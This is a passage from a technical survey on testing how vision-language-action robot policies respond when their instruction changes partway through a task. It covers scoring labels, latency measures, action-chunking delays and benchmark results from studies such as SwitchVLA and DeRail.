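Simulators usually have a success check for each task, for example that the bowl is resting on the plate. At each step after the switch, the tester can run the checks for every task in the scene and label the run with the first task whose check passes. If no check passes, the tester needs another rule, based on the object the robot last handled.

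| Between the switch point and the time limit | Label |
|---|---|
| B's check passes first | Redirects |
| A's check passes first | Finishes A; add "then B" if B follows |
| Another task's check passes first | Completes a third task; add "then B" if B follows |
| No check passes, and the robot last handled B's object | Redirects, but fails at B |
| No check passes, and the robot last handled A's object or ended nearer to it | Stalls, with drift towards A |
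| None of these | Stalls |

A robot that abandons goal A, reaches for the right object and misses has responded to the new goal, even though a table of success rates would count the run as a failure. The fourth row separates such runs from those where the robot ignored B. The fifth row covers runs where the robot drifts partway towards A and then completes B. The robot has redirected in these runs, and the scorer should record the drift separately as residual pursuit.

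Most studies report only whether the agent eventually completed B. A robot that closes the oven and then puts the bowl in the sink passes by that standard. That may be fine if the user only wanted the bowl in the sink eventually, but the score wouldn't show that the robot failed to leave the oven alone.

Third tasks need their own label because completing one doesn't show that the robot is still pursuing A. *DeRail* groups them with continued pursuit of A as *trajectory hijacking*, in which the robot follows a familiar route for the wrong task. This makes sense for its purpose of correcting the robot. But if the goal changes from the bowl to the stove and the robot ends up moving the cream cheese, counting that as continued pursuit of the first goal would exaggerate how often first goals persist.

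These rules need adjusting for some pairs. If A is to put the bowl on the stove and B is to put it on the plate, both tasks involve handling the bowl, so the scorer has to go by where the robot takes it. If the robot is holding A's object at the switch point, putting it down safely shouldn't count as drift. But if it is holding the bowl just above A's destination, the quickest safe release also completes A. The simplest solution is to avoid that switch point, or to run the expert controller from it and count as drift only the actions the expert didn't need.

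A robot can also pass a success check by accident. When *DeRail* replaced all the camera images with a plain colour, π0 and π0.5 still succeeded in 6.8% and 7.4% of runs on LIBERO-Goal. The robots made nearly the same movement every time, which took them towards the stove and sometimes bumped the knob. A tester who uses "turn on the stove" as B should find out how often a robot does it by accident.

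Some runs shouldn't get a label. Zhang and colleagues discard episodes in which the switch never happens or B is already true when it does, and replace them with the next random starting arrangement. They use the same arrangements with and without their correction method. In their real-robot tests, which included physical disturbances as well as changes of instruction, 21 of 100 runs without the method ended in a collision or an emergency stop by the operator. Calling these runs stalls would be misleading, because the robot may have been moving steadily toward the wrong object when the operator stopped it.

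With physical robots, people usually have to label the videos. They can score each video separately, without knowing which policy or memory condition they are watching, and compare labels before anyone resolves disagreements.

### SwitchVLA and the orderly exit from a task

*SwitchVLA* tested its policy and two existing VLAs on eight LIBERO-Goal tasks, with nine pairs and 12 trials per pair at each stage. Its average success rates were:

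| Policy | No switch | Early switch | Mid switch | Late switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

All three can do the tasks separately, so incompetence at the tasks doesn't explain the drop in the first two rows. Results also vary a lot between pairs, and all of π0's successes after a mid switch came from two of the nine. One pair, from putting the wine bottle on the cabinet to pushing the plate, appears to be listed twice, with a late-switch score for SwitchVLA of 42% in one entry and 100% in the other. This could be a misprint. If it isn't, two sets of 12 trials of the same switch gave very different results.

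By the time of a late switch, the robot has already done the main action of A, so these switches don't really test whether it gives up A. *SwitchVLA* notes that the simulated robot stays in the pose it finished in instead of returning to its usual starting position. π0's 10.2% is therefore better evidence that it has trouble starting B from an unusual pose than that it is still pursuing A.

SwitchVLA handles changes of instruction by choosing between three modes. In *forward* mode, the robot carries on with the task that its current instruction specifies. If the instruction changes while the robot is touching an object, it enters *rollback* mode and reverses its recent movements. If the robot isn't touching anything when the instruction changes, it enters *advance* mode and moves to the usual starting pose for the new task. For example, if the robot has picked up a box of cookies when the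 user asks for a lemon, it should put the box back where it found it, move to the starting pose for the lemon task, and then fetch the lemon.

The policy learns this without any demonstrations of switching. For rollback, training takes a moment from a demonstration of A when the gripper is in contact, attaches the instruction for B, and uses the preceding movements in reverse order as the correct answer. For advance, it draws a straight line from the current joint angles to the average starting pose in the demonstrations of B. (The pseudocode in the appendix swaps the contact conditions for the two modes, presumably by mistake.) Both modes bring the robot back to a state from which its ordinary training covers B.

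The policy chooses a mode based on the previous instruction, the current instruction, and its last estimate of whether it was touching anything. If both instructions are "pick up the lemon", it should go forward. If the previous one was "pick up the cookies", it should first undo what it was doing. After each chunk of actions, the current instruction overwrites the previous one, so the record of the old goal lasts only one chunk after a switch.

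Memory of A can help an agent switch goals. SwitchVLA carries information about A past the switch point and uses it to leave A cleanly. Clearing that information would probably make the switch worse, so the previous section's measure of how much memory adds to pursuit of A should come out negative. Finding the words "pick up the cookies" in the robot's memory after the switch would not prove that it was still pursuing that goal.

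It is less clear that the record is necessary. *SwitchVLA* reports an experiment with real robots on two pairs of tasks, in which a stripped-down version of the policy completed 0% of mid switches. Adding the contact signal raised this to 95.8%, and also training the policy to predict the mode raised it to 100%. The experiment didn't vary the previous instruction separately. On one of the pairs, training the stripped-down version on 200 extra demonstrations of switching raised its mid-switch score from 0% to 91.7%. Collecting such data for every pair of tasks would be impractical, as the paper points out, but the result suggests that a policy can learn an orderly exit from examples without an explicit mode.

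A trial succeeds only if the robot reaches the intended stage of A without a mistake, responds to the new instruction as the three modes prescribe, and then completes B. It fails if the robot drops an object, goes straight to the lemon with the cookies still in hand, or throws the cookies across the table, even if it then fetches the lemon perfectly. This standard is sensible for a shop or a kitchen, but SwitchVLA was designed to meet it and π0 wasn't.

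The criterion can even penalise a good decision. One of the nine pairs changes the instruction from putting the bowl on the stove to putting it on the plate. If the robot is already holding the bowl, the quickest way to do B is to carry it straight to the plate, but the criterion, read literally, requires the robot to put the bowl back first.

A robot can therefore fail under this criterion without ignoring B. In the real-robot trials, π0 failed all 288 mid switches, although it had succeeded in 50% and 75% of early switches at the two workstations. *SwitchVLA* reports that failures after mid switches across its real-robot trials included dropping objects as well as neglecting the new instruction. Failures after early switches often came from moving to the wrong position, and those after late switches from halting or misplacing the object. A robot that drops the cookies as soon as the instruction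 changes to "lemon" may have responded too abruptly to the new goal, which is close to the opposite of persisting with the old one.

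## How long an agent takes to redirect

Two robots can each complete B in 90% of runs after a switch, even though one redirects immediately and the other spends ten more seconds on A. Those ten seconds would matter a great deal if the user changed the goal because a child was standing next to the oven. The length of the delay also gives a clue to its cause, because queued actions alone can't explain why a robot continues with A through several new action chunks.

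### Three times to record

After the switch point, a tester can record three times:

1. *First departure* is the first step at which the agent acts differently from how it would have acted if the goal had stayed at A.
2. *First match* is the first step, at or after the departure, at which the agent acts as if someone had just given it B in its current state, with no queue or memory left over from A.
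3. *Completion* is the step at which B's success check passes.

Redirection latency runs from the switch point to the first match, because by then the agent has both left A and started on B.

Suppose a robot on a line moves one cell per step, with A at +10 and B at −10. The goal changes from A to B when the robot is at +6 with two queued actions left. It walks on to +8, turns, and reaches B 20 steps after the switch. A robot that turned immediately would take 16 steps. The two-step delay adds four steps because the robot also has to walk back over the two extra cells.

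Two other robots could take the same 20 steps for different reasons:

| Robot | Steps before first departure | Steps before first match | Steps to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has two queued actions left | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Stands still at +6 for four steps, then walks west | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Turns at once, but pauses for four steps on the way | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only the robot in the first row pursues A after the switch, and the completion time alone doesn't identify it.

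The cost of a delay also depends on where B is. If a robot that can move in any direction travels d steps on its old course after the switch, and B is far away at an angle θ to that course, the delay adds roughly

d × (1 − cos θ)

steps to the completion time. That comes to 2d if B is directly behind the robot, d if B is off to one side, and nothing if B is straight ahead. To compare delays across pairs of tasks, a tester should therefore look at the first departure and first match, or at least subtract the best possible completion time from the same state.

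### How different is different enough?

Since two runs can differ even when the goal is the same, the tester needs a measure of difference and a threshold that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. One common measure, for two distributions p and q over actions, is

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a robot steps east 90% of the time under A but only 30% of the time after the switch, and otherwise steps west, D is 0.6.

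The tester can save the simulator state at the switch point and start 200 runs from it, 100 with the goal changed to B and 100 with the goal left at A. Let p_t be the distribution of actions t steps later in the switched runs, and a_t the distribution in the unswitched runs. The first departure is the first t at which the distance D(p_t, a_t) exceeds a threshold ε. Until then the two groups have behaved alike and so passed through the same range of states, which means only the change of goal can explain the difference.

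To set ε, the tester collects 200 unswitched runs, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and records the largest D between the groups at any step. After 1,000 such splits, the tester can choose the ε that the largest D exceeded in only 5% of them. The tester uses the largest D because a threshold that D crosses by chance 5% of the time at each step would produce about 15 false crossings in a 300-step run.

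To find the first match, the tester copies the current state at every step, clears the copy's memory and queue, gives it B, and records its next action. The first match is the first step after the agent has departed from A at which its actions differ from the copies' actions by no more than two sets of copies differ from each other. Without the departure condition, the habit-follower would match immediately, since it also walks east with a blank memory. If the agent and its copies both stall, an expert controller's actions are a better reference than the copies' actions.

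A match is weaker evidence than a departure, because it only means the tester found no difference. With ten runs per group, the threshold for a departure would be so high that almost any result would count as a match.

### When a prompt change is invisible

A tester can observe latency only where A and B require different actions. Suppose A is at +5, B is further along the same path at +10, and the goal changes from A to B when the robot is at +3. A robot that immediately adopts B keeps walking east, and so does one that ignores the switch. Their behavior first differs at +5, where the robot that ignored the switch stops and the other keeps going. A tester who starts counting at the switch would record a two-step delay for the robot that adopted B immediately.

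The count of steps should start at the first step where tasks A and B require different actions, which the expert controller can identify. Standing still is a convenient choice for B because it conflicts with A whenever A requires movement.

The policy's actions are not a reliable guide to this step. *DeRail* gave a policy four different instructions with the same camera image, and in some states the predicted actions nearly overlapped. The tasks included turning on a stove and putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, so the policy was probably insensitive to its instruction, rather than the tasks starting the same way. If the expert's actions differ between the two goals and the policy's don't, the policy has failed to redirect. If the expert's actions are also the same, the tester needs to wait or choose another pair of goals.

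### Delays that need no stored goal

A robot that uses action chunks takes account of a new goal only when it computes a new chunk. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long such a robot takes to respond to an event at a random moment. Let t_infer be the time between sending an observation to the policy and receiving new actions, and t_exec the time the robot spends executing actions from each chunk. If the robot pauses while the policy computes, which is called *synchronous* execution, its reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between

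t_infer and 2 × t_infer + t_exec

In *asynchronous* execution, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, and the upper limit on reaction time drops to t_infer + t_exec. The robot reacts fastest to an event just before the policy receives an observation and slowest to one just after, because it then has to wait for the next observation and for the policy to process it.

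For the VLA π0.5 on a fast graphics card, Lu and colleagues measured an inference time (t_infer) of 80 ms. Executing three actions at 30 per second takes 100 ms, and the average asynchronous reaction time is t_infer plus half of that, or 80 + 50 = 130 ms. On a cheaper card, t_infer rises to about 303 ms and the average reaction time to 470 ms. The network and its goal input are the same, so a robot could keep pursuing an old goal more than three times as long only because its hardware is slower.

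These averages assume the shortest workable t_exec, and many robots execute far more actions per chunk. In their tests of π0.5, Black and colleagues used a synchronous baseline that executed 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions per second. Computation and network delay took about 90 ms. By the formula above, that robot would take between 0.09 and 0.68 seconds to react. The half-second limit given earlier for such a robot did not include computation time.

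In a switch test, the tester decides when the goal changes. If a robot executes ten actions per chunk, the queue is empty at step 20, but nine actions are still waiting at step 21. A tester who always switches at the same step could get a very consistent latency that mostly reflects where that step falls in the chunk. Testers can avoid this problem by switching at random steps or just before the policy computes a new chunk.

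*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) treats smooth movement and quick response as separate properties, since a robot can have a continuous supply of actions and still react slowly. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains why. If computing a new chunk takes d steps, the robot spends those steps executing actions from the previous chunk. After a switch, even a policy that follows the new goal perfectly would therefore spend d steps on A.

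A method for smoothing the join between chunks may prolong this. Black and colleagues pull each new chunk towards the actions left over from the old one, with a weight for each action. In their illustration, with 16 actions per chunk and a delay of four steps, the first four actions get a weight of 1 because the robot will execute the old versions anyway. By their formula, the weight then falls to 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth, 0.01 for the eleventh and zero for the last five. They didn't test the method with changed instructions. But if the old chunk served A and the new one is for B, we expect some drift towards A even in actions the policy computed after the switch.

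Momentum adds a delay that does not depend on the policy. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 2.5 m/s² needs 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop.

Some robots combine a large, slow planner with a small, fast controller. If only the planner reads the instruction, and it does so every two seconds, the controller will keep pursuing the old subgoal after a switch at a random time for an average of one second plus the planner's computing time.

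| Source of delay | How to measure it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions left in the chunk | Log the length of the queue at the switch | Discard the queue |
| Interval between chunks | Vary the number of actions executed per chunk | Switch just before the policy computes a chunk |
| Computation and network | Time-stamp each observation and the command that results from it | Pause the simulator during computation |
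| Pull towards the old chunk | Repeat the test with the smoothing turned off | Compute the first chunk for B without the old one |
| Momentum | Have the expert controller turn from the same position and speed | Switch when the arm is nearly still, or time commands instead of movements |
| Slow high-level planner | Log when the subgoal changes | Make the planner update at the switch |

Testers should measure the computation delay in each run instead of assuming a fixed value. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) reports that the delay varies with network conditions, GPU scheduling, and the number of queued commands. If a physical robot pauses to compute, counting controller steps instead of seconds excludes the pauses from the result. Black and colleagues plot progress against both controller steps and elapsed time.

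*DeRail*, which discards the queue, also clears any cached context at the switch, so neither can explain the failures it reports.

Varying the number of actions per chunk can also show whether the first chunk computed for the new goal, B, is enough to turn the robot. If it is, then with asynchronous execution and random switch points, average latency should rise by half a second for every extra second of t_exec, because the switch comes halfway through the cycle on average. If a recurrent policy instead needs three calls with the new goal before its hidden state stops steering the robot toward A, the two additional calls each add a full t_exec, so latency rises by 2.5 seconds per extra second. A slope well above one half means that the first chunk wasn't enough, but memory isn't necessarily the reason. A memoryless policy may also need several chunks to get out of an awkward position, and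 the memory-cleared control can distinguish the two explanations.

### Reaching for a target that jumps

Movement scientists have timed such corrections for decades. In a *double-step* experiment, a person or animal reaches for a target that jumps to a new location before the hand gets there. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and Massey (1981), in *Spatial trajectories and reaction times of aimed movements*, did this with three rhesus monkeys, changing the target 50 to 400 ms after it first appeared. The hand set off towards the first target, reversed, and went to the second. The time it spent moving towards the first target increased linearly with the delay before the change.

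Suppose a monkey takes R ms to respond to any target, and the target changes I ms after it appears. The hand starts moving at R and reverses at I + R, so it moves towards the first target for I ms. A later change therefore produces a longer movement towards the first target, even if the monkey's commitment to that target doesn't strengthen with time. Consistent with a constant reaction time, Georgopoulos and colleagues found no marked delay beyond the usual reaction time, and concluded that a new target can interrupt the movement at any moment.

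People can correct a reach faster than they can start one. Smeets, Oostwoud Wijdenes and Brenner (2016), in *Movement Adjustments Have Short Latencies*, put the latency of a correction at about 100 ms when the target jumps, roughly half the time it takes to start a new movement in response to the same jump. They argue that starting a movement requires detecting that something has changed, while correcting one requires only an up-to-date estimate of where the target is. In support, they cite experiments in which the target jumped during an eye movement and people's hands followed it even though they hadn't noticed the jump.

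The reader on the line works similarly. It moves towards whatever its goal input shows and never has to detect a change. SwitchVLA compares the current instruction with the previous one. Both designs can redirect quickly, so we can't infer from a short latency whether the agent detected the change in its goal.

Human latencies make a poor standard for robots that follow written instructions. In *Intercepting moving targets*, Brenner, Bom and Smeets (2026) asked 22 people to hit a moving disk that jumped one centimetre to the left or right. Participants responded to the jump in about 114 ms, whether they slid a finger through the disk or tapped on it. Brenner, Bom and Smeets also note that people respond more slowly when they have to follow a special rule, such as moving opposite to the target, or redirect towards a location shown by a symbol. Changing a robot's instruction from "close the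 oven" to "put the bowl in the sink" is more like giving someone a new symbol than moving the target of their reach.

The movement scientists' methods are more useful to a robot tester than their numbers. Oostwoud Wijdenes, Brenner and Smeets (2013), in *Analysis of methods to determine the latency of online movement adjustments*, simulated thousands of reaches in which every correction began exactly 100 ms after the jump, then checked how well three methods recovered that figure:

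- The threshold method takes the first moment at which the difference between corrected and ordinary movements exceeds 10% of its peak.
- The confidence-interval method takes the first moment at which the corrected movements differ significantly from ordinary ones.
- The extrapolation method draws a straight line through the points where the difference reaches 25% and 75% of its peak, and extends the line back to zero.

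If the difference reaches 25% of its peak at 130 ms and 75% at 190 ms, for example, the line crosses zero at 100 ms. Extrapolation from acceleration, averaged over 20 trials, gave the most reliable estimates. The other two methods have to wait until the correction stands out from the noise, which takes longer when the correction is gentle. A robot that swerves could therefore appear to react sooner than one that turns gradually, even if both start turning at the same moment. (Extrapolation assumes that the difference grows steadily at first. A chunked robot may change course abruptly between chunks, in which case the command log is more informative than a fitted line.)

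Averaging trials can also make the latency estimate too short, because the average starts to deviate as soon as the fastest trial does. *Online Control of Prehension Predicts Performance on a Standardized Motor Assessment Test*, a study of children aged 8 to 12, estimated the latency of the same corrections in several ways. The mean was 342 ms when the analysis treated each trial separately and 299 ms when it averaged the trials first. An estimate based on total movement time gave 235 ms. Differences of this size could easily reverse a ranking of two robots if their testers used different methods.

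The threshold ε has the same bias because it compares whole groups of runs. If 20% of runs turn at step 2 and the others at step 30, the group counts as departing from A at step 2. To measure each run's latency, the tester can find the first step at which that run does something very rare in unswitched runs and keeps doing it for several steps.

It also helps to measure the start and end of a correction separately. *Hedging Your Bets* measured how fully people compensated for a target jump when they had different amounts of time to prepare again. The time at which compensation reached 5% varied with the size of the jump, but the time at which it reached 95% did not vary significantly. A study's conclusion about whether larger jumps take longer to correct would therefore depend on which of these times it recorded.

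### Runs that never redirect

Some runs reach the time limit without ever turning to B. They have no latency to record, but a switch test still needs to count them. *Visual Online Control of Goal-Directed Aiming Movements in Children* excluded three children from its latency analysis because their movements showed no correction in one of the conditions. This was reasonable for estimating how quickly children correct when they do.

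Leaving out runs can also hide a weakness in the measurement. In the simulations by Oostwoud Wijdenes and colleagues, every movement contained a correction, but the confidence-interval method, applied to hand position in single trials, missed the correction in 1,578 of 12,000 cases. A tester who saw no departure in 13% of real runs might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the switch in every one of those runs.

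A run that ends at step 200 without redirecting still carries information, because it shows that the latency is more than 200 steps. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The following invented results, from 100 runs per agent with a limit of 200 steps, show what happens when a tester drops the censored runs:

| Agent | Completes B at step 30 | Completes B at step 100 | Never completes B | Mean over successes |
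|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 runs | 0 runs | 80 runs | 30 steps |
| Y | 20 runs | 70 runs | 10 runs | 84 steps |

Agent Y has completed at least as many runs as agent X at every point after the switch. X looks almost three times as fast only because it never completes the harder runs that raise Y's mean.

Counting each failure as 200 steps changes the means to 166 for X and 96 for Y. This ranks the agents sensibly, but the means depend on the limit: with the same behaviour and a limit of 1,000 steps, they would be 806 and 176. *DeRail* reports an average episode time of 12.13 seconds with its correction method and 14.14 without, and attributes the difference to more runs finishing before the limit. These averages are a fair measure of how long the experiments took, but they aren't evidence that the successful robots turned any sooner.

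A cumulative success curve avoids the problem. It shows the share of all runs that have succeeded within k steps of the switch:

S(k) = (number of runs that complete B within k steps) / (number of runs)

Runs that never succeed count in the denominator but not the numerator. The curves for X and Y both jump to 20% at step 30. X's curve stays there, while Y's jumps to 90% at step 100. Raising the time limit extends each curve to the right without changing the part already drawn. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language-model agents that browse the web, counting the agent's actions after an interruption.

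The curve levels off at the share of runs that succeed within the limit, and its rise shows how soon they do. A curve for the memory-cleared control is a useful comparison. If the curve with memory is further to the right but reaches the same height, memory delays the agent but doesn't prevent it from completing B within the limit. If the curve with memory levels off lower, remembering the A phase prevents the agent from completing B within the limit in some runs.

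If a power cut stops a run at step 50, before the agent has redirected, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard correction that counts the run up to step 50 and then removes it from the group of runs that could still redirect. This works only if the cause of the stop is unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If an operator hits the emergency stop because the arm is about to crash into the wrong object, the operator is responding to the behaviour the test is meant to measure, so the run should stay in the denominator as one that never redirected.

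The tester can draw the same kind of curve for first departure. If chunking is the only source of delay, switch points are random and execution is asynchronous, the formula from Lu and colleagues implies a curve that stays at zero until t_infer, then rises in a straight line to 100% at t_infer + t_exec. For π0.5 on the faster card, it would rise between 80 and 180 ms. Suppose the tester times commands rather than movements, and 60% of runs depart from A by 180 ms while the others continue with A for ten seconds. The queue can explain the short delay in the first group but not the behaviour of the second. After ten seconds, those robots have computed about a hundred new chunks with B as the goal input, so something other than leftover actions is keeping them on A.

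## Continued pursuit of the first task in robots with no memory of it

A robot that is still working on A long after its queued actions have run out may be remembering A. *DeRail* tests robots without such memory by removing everything a policy could carry over from before the switch. Most of the policies still usually fail at B when the switch comes late.

### Two benchmarks with nothing carried over

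*DeRail* tested five policies: three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and two world-action models (Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA), which also learn to predict how a scene will change. According to their published scores, all five complete more than 95% of LIBERO-Goal runs when the instruction stays the same.

In the online benchmark, LIBERO-Goal-Switch, every run begins with the arm and objects in the same places. The robot pursues A for 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps before the instruction changes to B. The ten tasks form 90 ordered pairs, and each policy attempts each pair once at each switch point, for 360 runs per policy. The resets at the switch also clear the context that LingBot-VA keeps from one action chunk to the next.

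CALVIN-Custom-Switch uses a table with a red, a pink and a blue block and a button. The robot learns four tasks, lifting each of the three blocks and pressing the button, from 50 scripted demonstrations per task, none of which contains a switch. Each test run starts from a saved state partway through the first task, A, and the robot receives only the instruction for the new task, B. With 20 arrangements of the objects, four choices of A and three of B, there are 240 runs for each range of switch points. The ranges are measured along a scripted 30-step approach to A's object, so a state from steps 15–21 is 50–70% of the way there.

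The table shows how often each policy completed B, in per cent:

| Policy | LIBERO, step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | CALVIN, steps 9–15 | Steps 15–21 | Steps 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
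| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 25.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

On LIBERO-Goal-Switch, π0.5 falls from 90.0% to 34.4% when the switch comes 15 steps later. It then declines more slowly, to 28.9% at step 40 and 17.8% at step 60. On CALVIN-Custom-Switch, it completes 56, 14 and 2 of the 240 runs in the three ranges.

The LIBERO figures look fairly stable. Five repeats of the π0.5 test at step 25, with different random seeds, gave between 27.8% and 36.7%. When each pair of tasks had its own starting arrangement, π0 averaged 35.0% over the four switch points, compared with 36.9% from the shared start. But one run per pair is too few to tell which switches are hard for a policy.

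### No first goal to store

In CALVIN-Custom-Switch, a robot that lifts the red block when told to lift the blue one can't be sticking to an earlier instruction, because it never had one. Failure after a switch is good evidence of a stored goal only if robots that have stored nothing rarely fail, and here they normally fail.

The robots in LIBERO-Goal-Switch received the first task, A, but they have no memory of it after the switch. A can then affect their behavior only through the physical situation their earlier actions created.

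The scripted saved states seem no harder for π0.5 than the states it reaches on its own. *DeRail* also ran an online version in the CALVIN scene, where each policy pursued A under its own control before the switch. The paper gives some of those outcomes both as a share of all runs and as a share of failures, so the success rates can be calculated. For π0.5 they are about 15%, 6% and 0% in the three ranges, compared with 23.3%, 5.8% and 0.8% from the saved states. In an earlier range, steps 3–9, π0.5 succeeded in about 65% of online runs, so most of the drop in success happens between the first few steps and the middle of the approach.

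### What the failing robots do instead

Robots that fail at B are not necessarily finishing A. In the online CALVIN runs, of which each policy had 960, *DeRail* counted a *wrong-task completion* whenever a robot failed at B but completed another task. These completions made up 17.5% of failures for OpenVLA-OFT, 17.0% for π0 and 14.6% for π0.5, but only 3.1% for LingBot-VA and 1.3% for Fast-WAM.

Most failures therefore complete no task. The share that finish A can be no higher than these figures and is probably lower, because A is only one of three possible wrong tasks. The share of failures that complete a wrong task grows when the switch comes later. For π0, it rises from zero for switches in steps 3–9 to 31.4% for switches in steps 21–27, as we would expect if a robot that is nearly touching an object tends to go on to pick it up.

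*DeRail*'s broader category of trajectory hijacking also includes runs in which the robot only drifts towards another task's route. The proposed cause is a *trajectory prior*, a learned tendency to do whatever usually came next in training. Hardly any of the demonstrations show a gripper coming close to a bowl and then leaving to turn on the stove.

Drift could explain many of the runs that complete nothing. If a red and a blue block are 10 cm apart, and a policy's movements after the switch are 60% of the way from what it would do for red to what it would do for blue, the gripper comes down on bare table, 4 cm short of the blue block. Something like this happened on a physical arm in *DeRail*, which trained π0 to lift a red or a blue block and switched the instruction between them. In one pictured run, the gripper closed on nothing. Across both switch directions, the arm lifted the correct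 block in 14 of 40 trials after a switch at step 20 and in 8 of 40 after a switch at step 30. The paper gives no success rate for this arm without a switch, so these trials don't show how much of the failure the switch caused.

*CAST* (2025) describes another way a robot can fail to finish any task. When the scene allowed several plausible tasks, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth, a standard VLA often oscillated between them.

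Neither example shows how common drift is. *DeRail* counts completed wrong tasks but not partial drift, so its claim about the remaining 80–99% of failures rests on selected examples. Failures also qualify as drift very easily, because with four tasks on one small table, an arm that misses its target will usually move closer to one of the others. A stricter count would need to show that the arm moves towards A more often than it does when the same policy simply misses.

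### Telling a robot to stop

Standing still is a good choice for B because it requires no skill at reaching or grasping. *DeRail* fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short trajectories, starting from positions across the whole workspace, in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move. It mixed in 50 ordinary demonstrations so that the policy would keep its other skills. The robot then began each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and the instruction changed to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, giving 50 runs.

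The robot kept moving after the switch. Its gripper travelled an average of 7.85 cm in the first 20 steps, 20.44 cm in the first 50 and 41.29 cm in the first 100. After 100 steps, the gripper was 23.20 cm from its position at the switch on average, and at least 10 cm away in every run.

These averages come to about 0.4 cm per step throughout, so the arm wasn't coasting to a halt. The experimenters had discarded the queued actions, so the arm wasn't carrying those out either. The policy kept producing new movements while its instruction was "remain still".

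The test doesn't show that the robot was still pursuing A. *DeRail* measured how far the arm moved, but not how often it went on to complete the old task. It also has no runs in which the robot is told to "remain still" from its ordinary starting pose. If the arm moved from there too, the fine-tuning would have failed to teach the instruction, and the first task would have nothing to do with it. If the arm stayed still at the start but not partway through A, the visual-habit interpretation would be much stronger.

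### What the robot needs to see

Another experiment changed what the cameras showed. OpenVLA-OFT was partway to a bowl it had been told to put on a plate when the experimenters changed the instruction to "remain still". The policy had no special training on that phrase, so the phrase gave it little information except that the usual instruction was gone. The experimenters then let it run for 60 steps from each of 20 starting arrangements.

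| What the policy sees | Runs in which it lifts the bowl |
|---|---|
| Normal camera views | 20 of 20 |
| Only the robot and the bowl, with everything else masked | 17 of 20 |
| Both views frozen at the start-of-episode images | 0 of 20 |
| Robot hidden in the main view, wrist view frozen | 0 of 20 |

With normal views, the gripper ended up 14.17 cm closer to the bowl. With the original instruction it ended up 14.12 cm closer, so the instruction made practically no difference at this point in the task. The plate didn't matter much either, since the policy lifted the bowl in most runs even when the mask hid the plate it was supposed to go on.

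The bottom two rows suggest that the robot carries on because it can see its gripper near the bowl. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a policy that uses its cameras to guide the gripper would probably have trouble grasping anything with a frozen view, whatever its instruction. *DeRail* doesn't report how often the robot lifts the bowl with frozen views and the original instruction, which would show whether freezing the view removes the robot's tendency to continue the first task or only its ability to grasp.

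In a related condition, the views were normal but the arm started 5 or 10 cm above its usual starting pose, and the instruction was again "remain still". The arm never lifted the bowl, and in all 40 runs it finished closest to the route for turning on the stove. Starting a few centimetres higher may therefore be enough to lead the robot into a different familiar task when the instruction doesn't specify one.

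A further test shows that the robot isn't just replaying a fixed series of movements. OpenVLA-OFT spent 25 steps on opening a drawer, putting cream cheese in a bowl or turning on a stove. The experimenters then moved the gripper by up to 3 cm and let the policy continue. It completed the task in 92–100% of runs with the original instruction and 88–100% with "remain still", depending on the task and the distance. For the drawer, a 3 cm shift lowered the rate only from 98% to 92%.

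The robot therefore corrects for the shift and completes a task nobody is asking for, with no record of the original instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a policy that picks the wrong object and then follows that object when it is moved.

*DeRail* also gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction "remain still" from the start of LIBERO-Goal episodes, and the model completed the original task in 9.2% of them, about the rate expected if it picked one of the ten tasks at random. After 25 steps of pursuing a task, the completion rate was around 90% or higher, at least for the three tasks in the shift test. Partway through an episode, the arm's position is enough to select the task, much as it is for the habit-follower.

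The training data give a policy little incentive to learn to use its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on camera images with the instructions masked. The model succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the instructions. If the images already reveal the task, a policy can perform nearly as well without the instructions.

### Attraction to A or incompetence at B

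Suppose the goal changes from the red block to the blue one while the gripper is over the red block, and the robot fails to lift the blue block. One explanation is that the policy could lift the blue block from there, but seeing the gripper over the red block triggers a familiar continuation that overrides the new instruction. Another is that the policy learned to reach the blue block only from the usual starting pose. It would then fail from an arm position it has never seen in that task, even with no red block on the table.

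This difference matters for what we call persistence, because a robot drawn to the red block is pursuing A in at least a behavioural sense, while one that is lost on the way to the blue block isn't pursuing A.

The fall in success at later switch points fits both explanations equally well. In the shift test, the gripper was typically 1–2 cm from the demonstrated route for its own task and at least 6.4 cm from the routes for the other two. As the arm approaches A's object, it moves further into the region covered by A's demonstrations and, for most task pairs, further from the region covered by B's.

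The stop test and the bowl and drawer experiments favour attraction, because the robot continued a familiar task and standing still requires no new skill. Their weakness is that "remain still" doesn't compete with the old task as a real B would. A policy may fall back on A when it can't interpret the instruction, yet still follow an instruction it can interpret.

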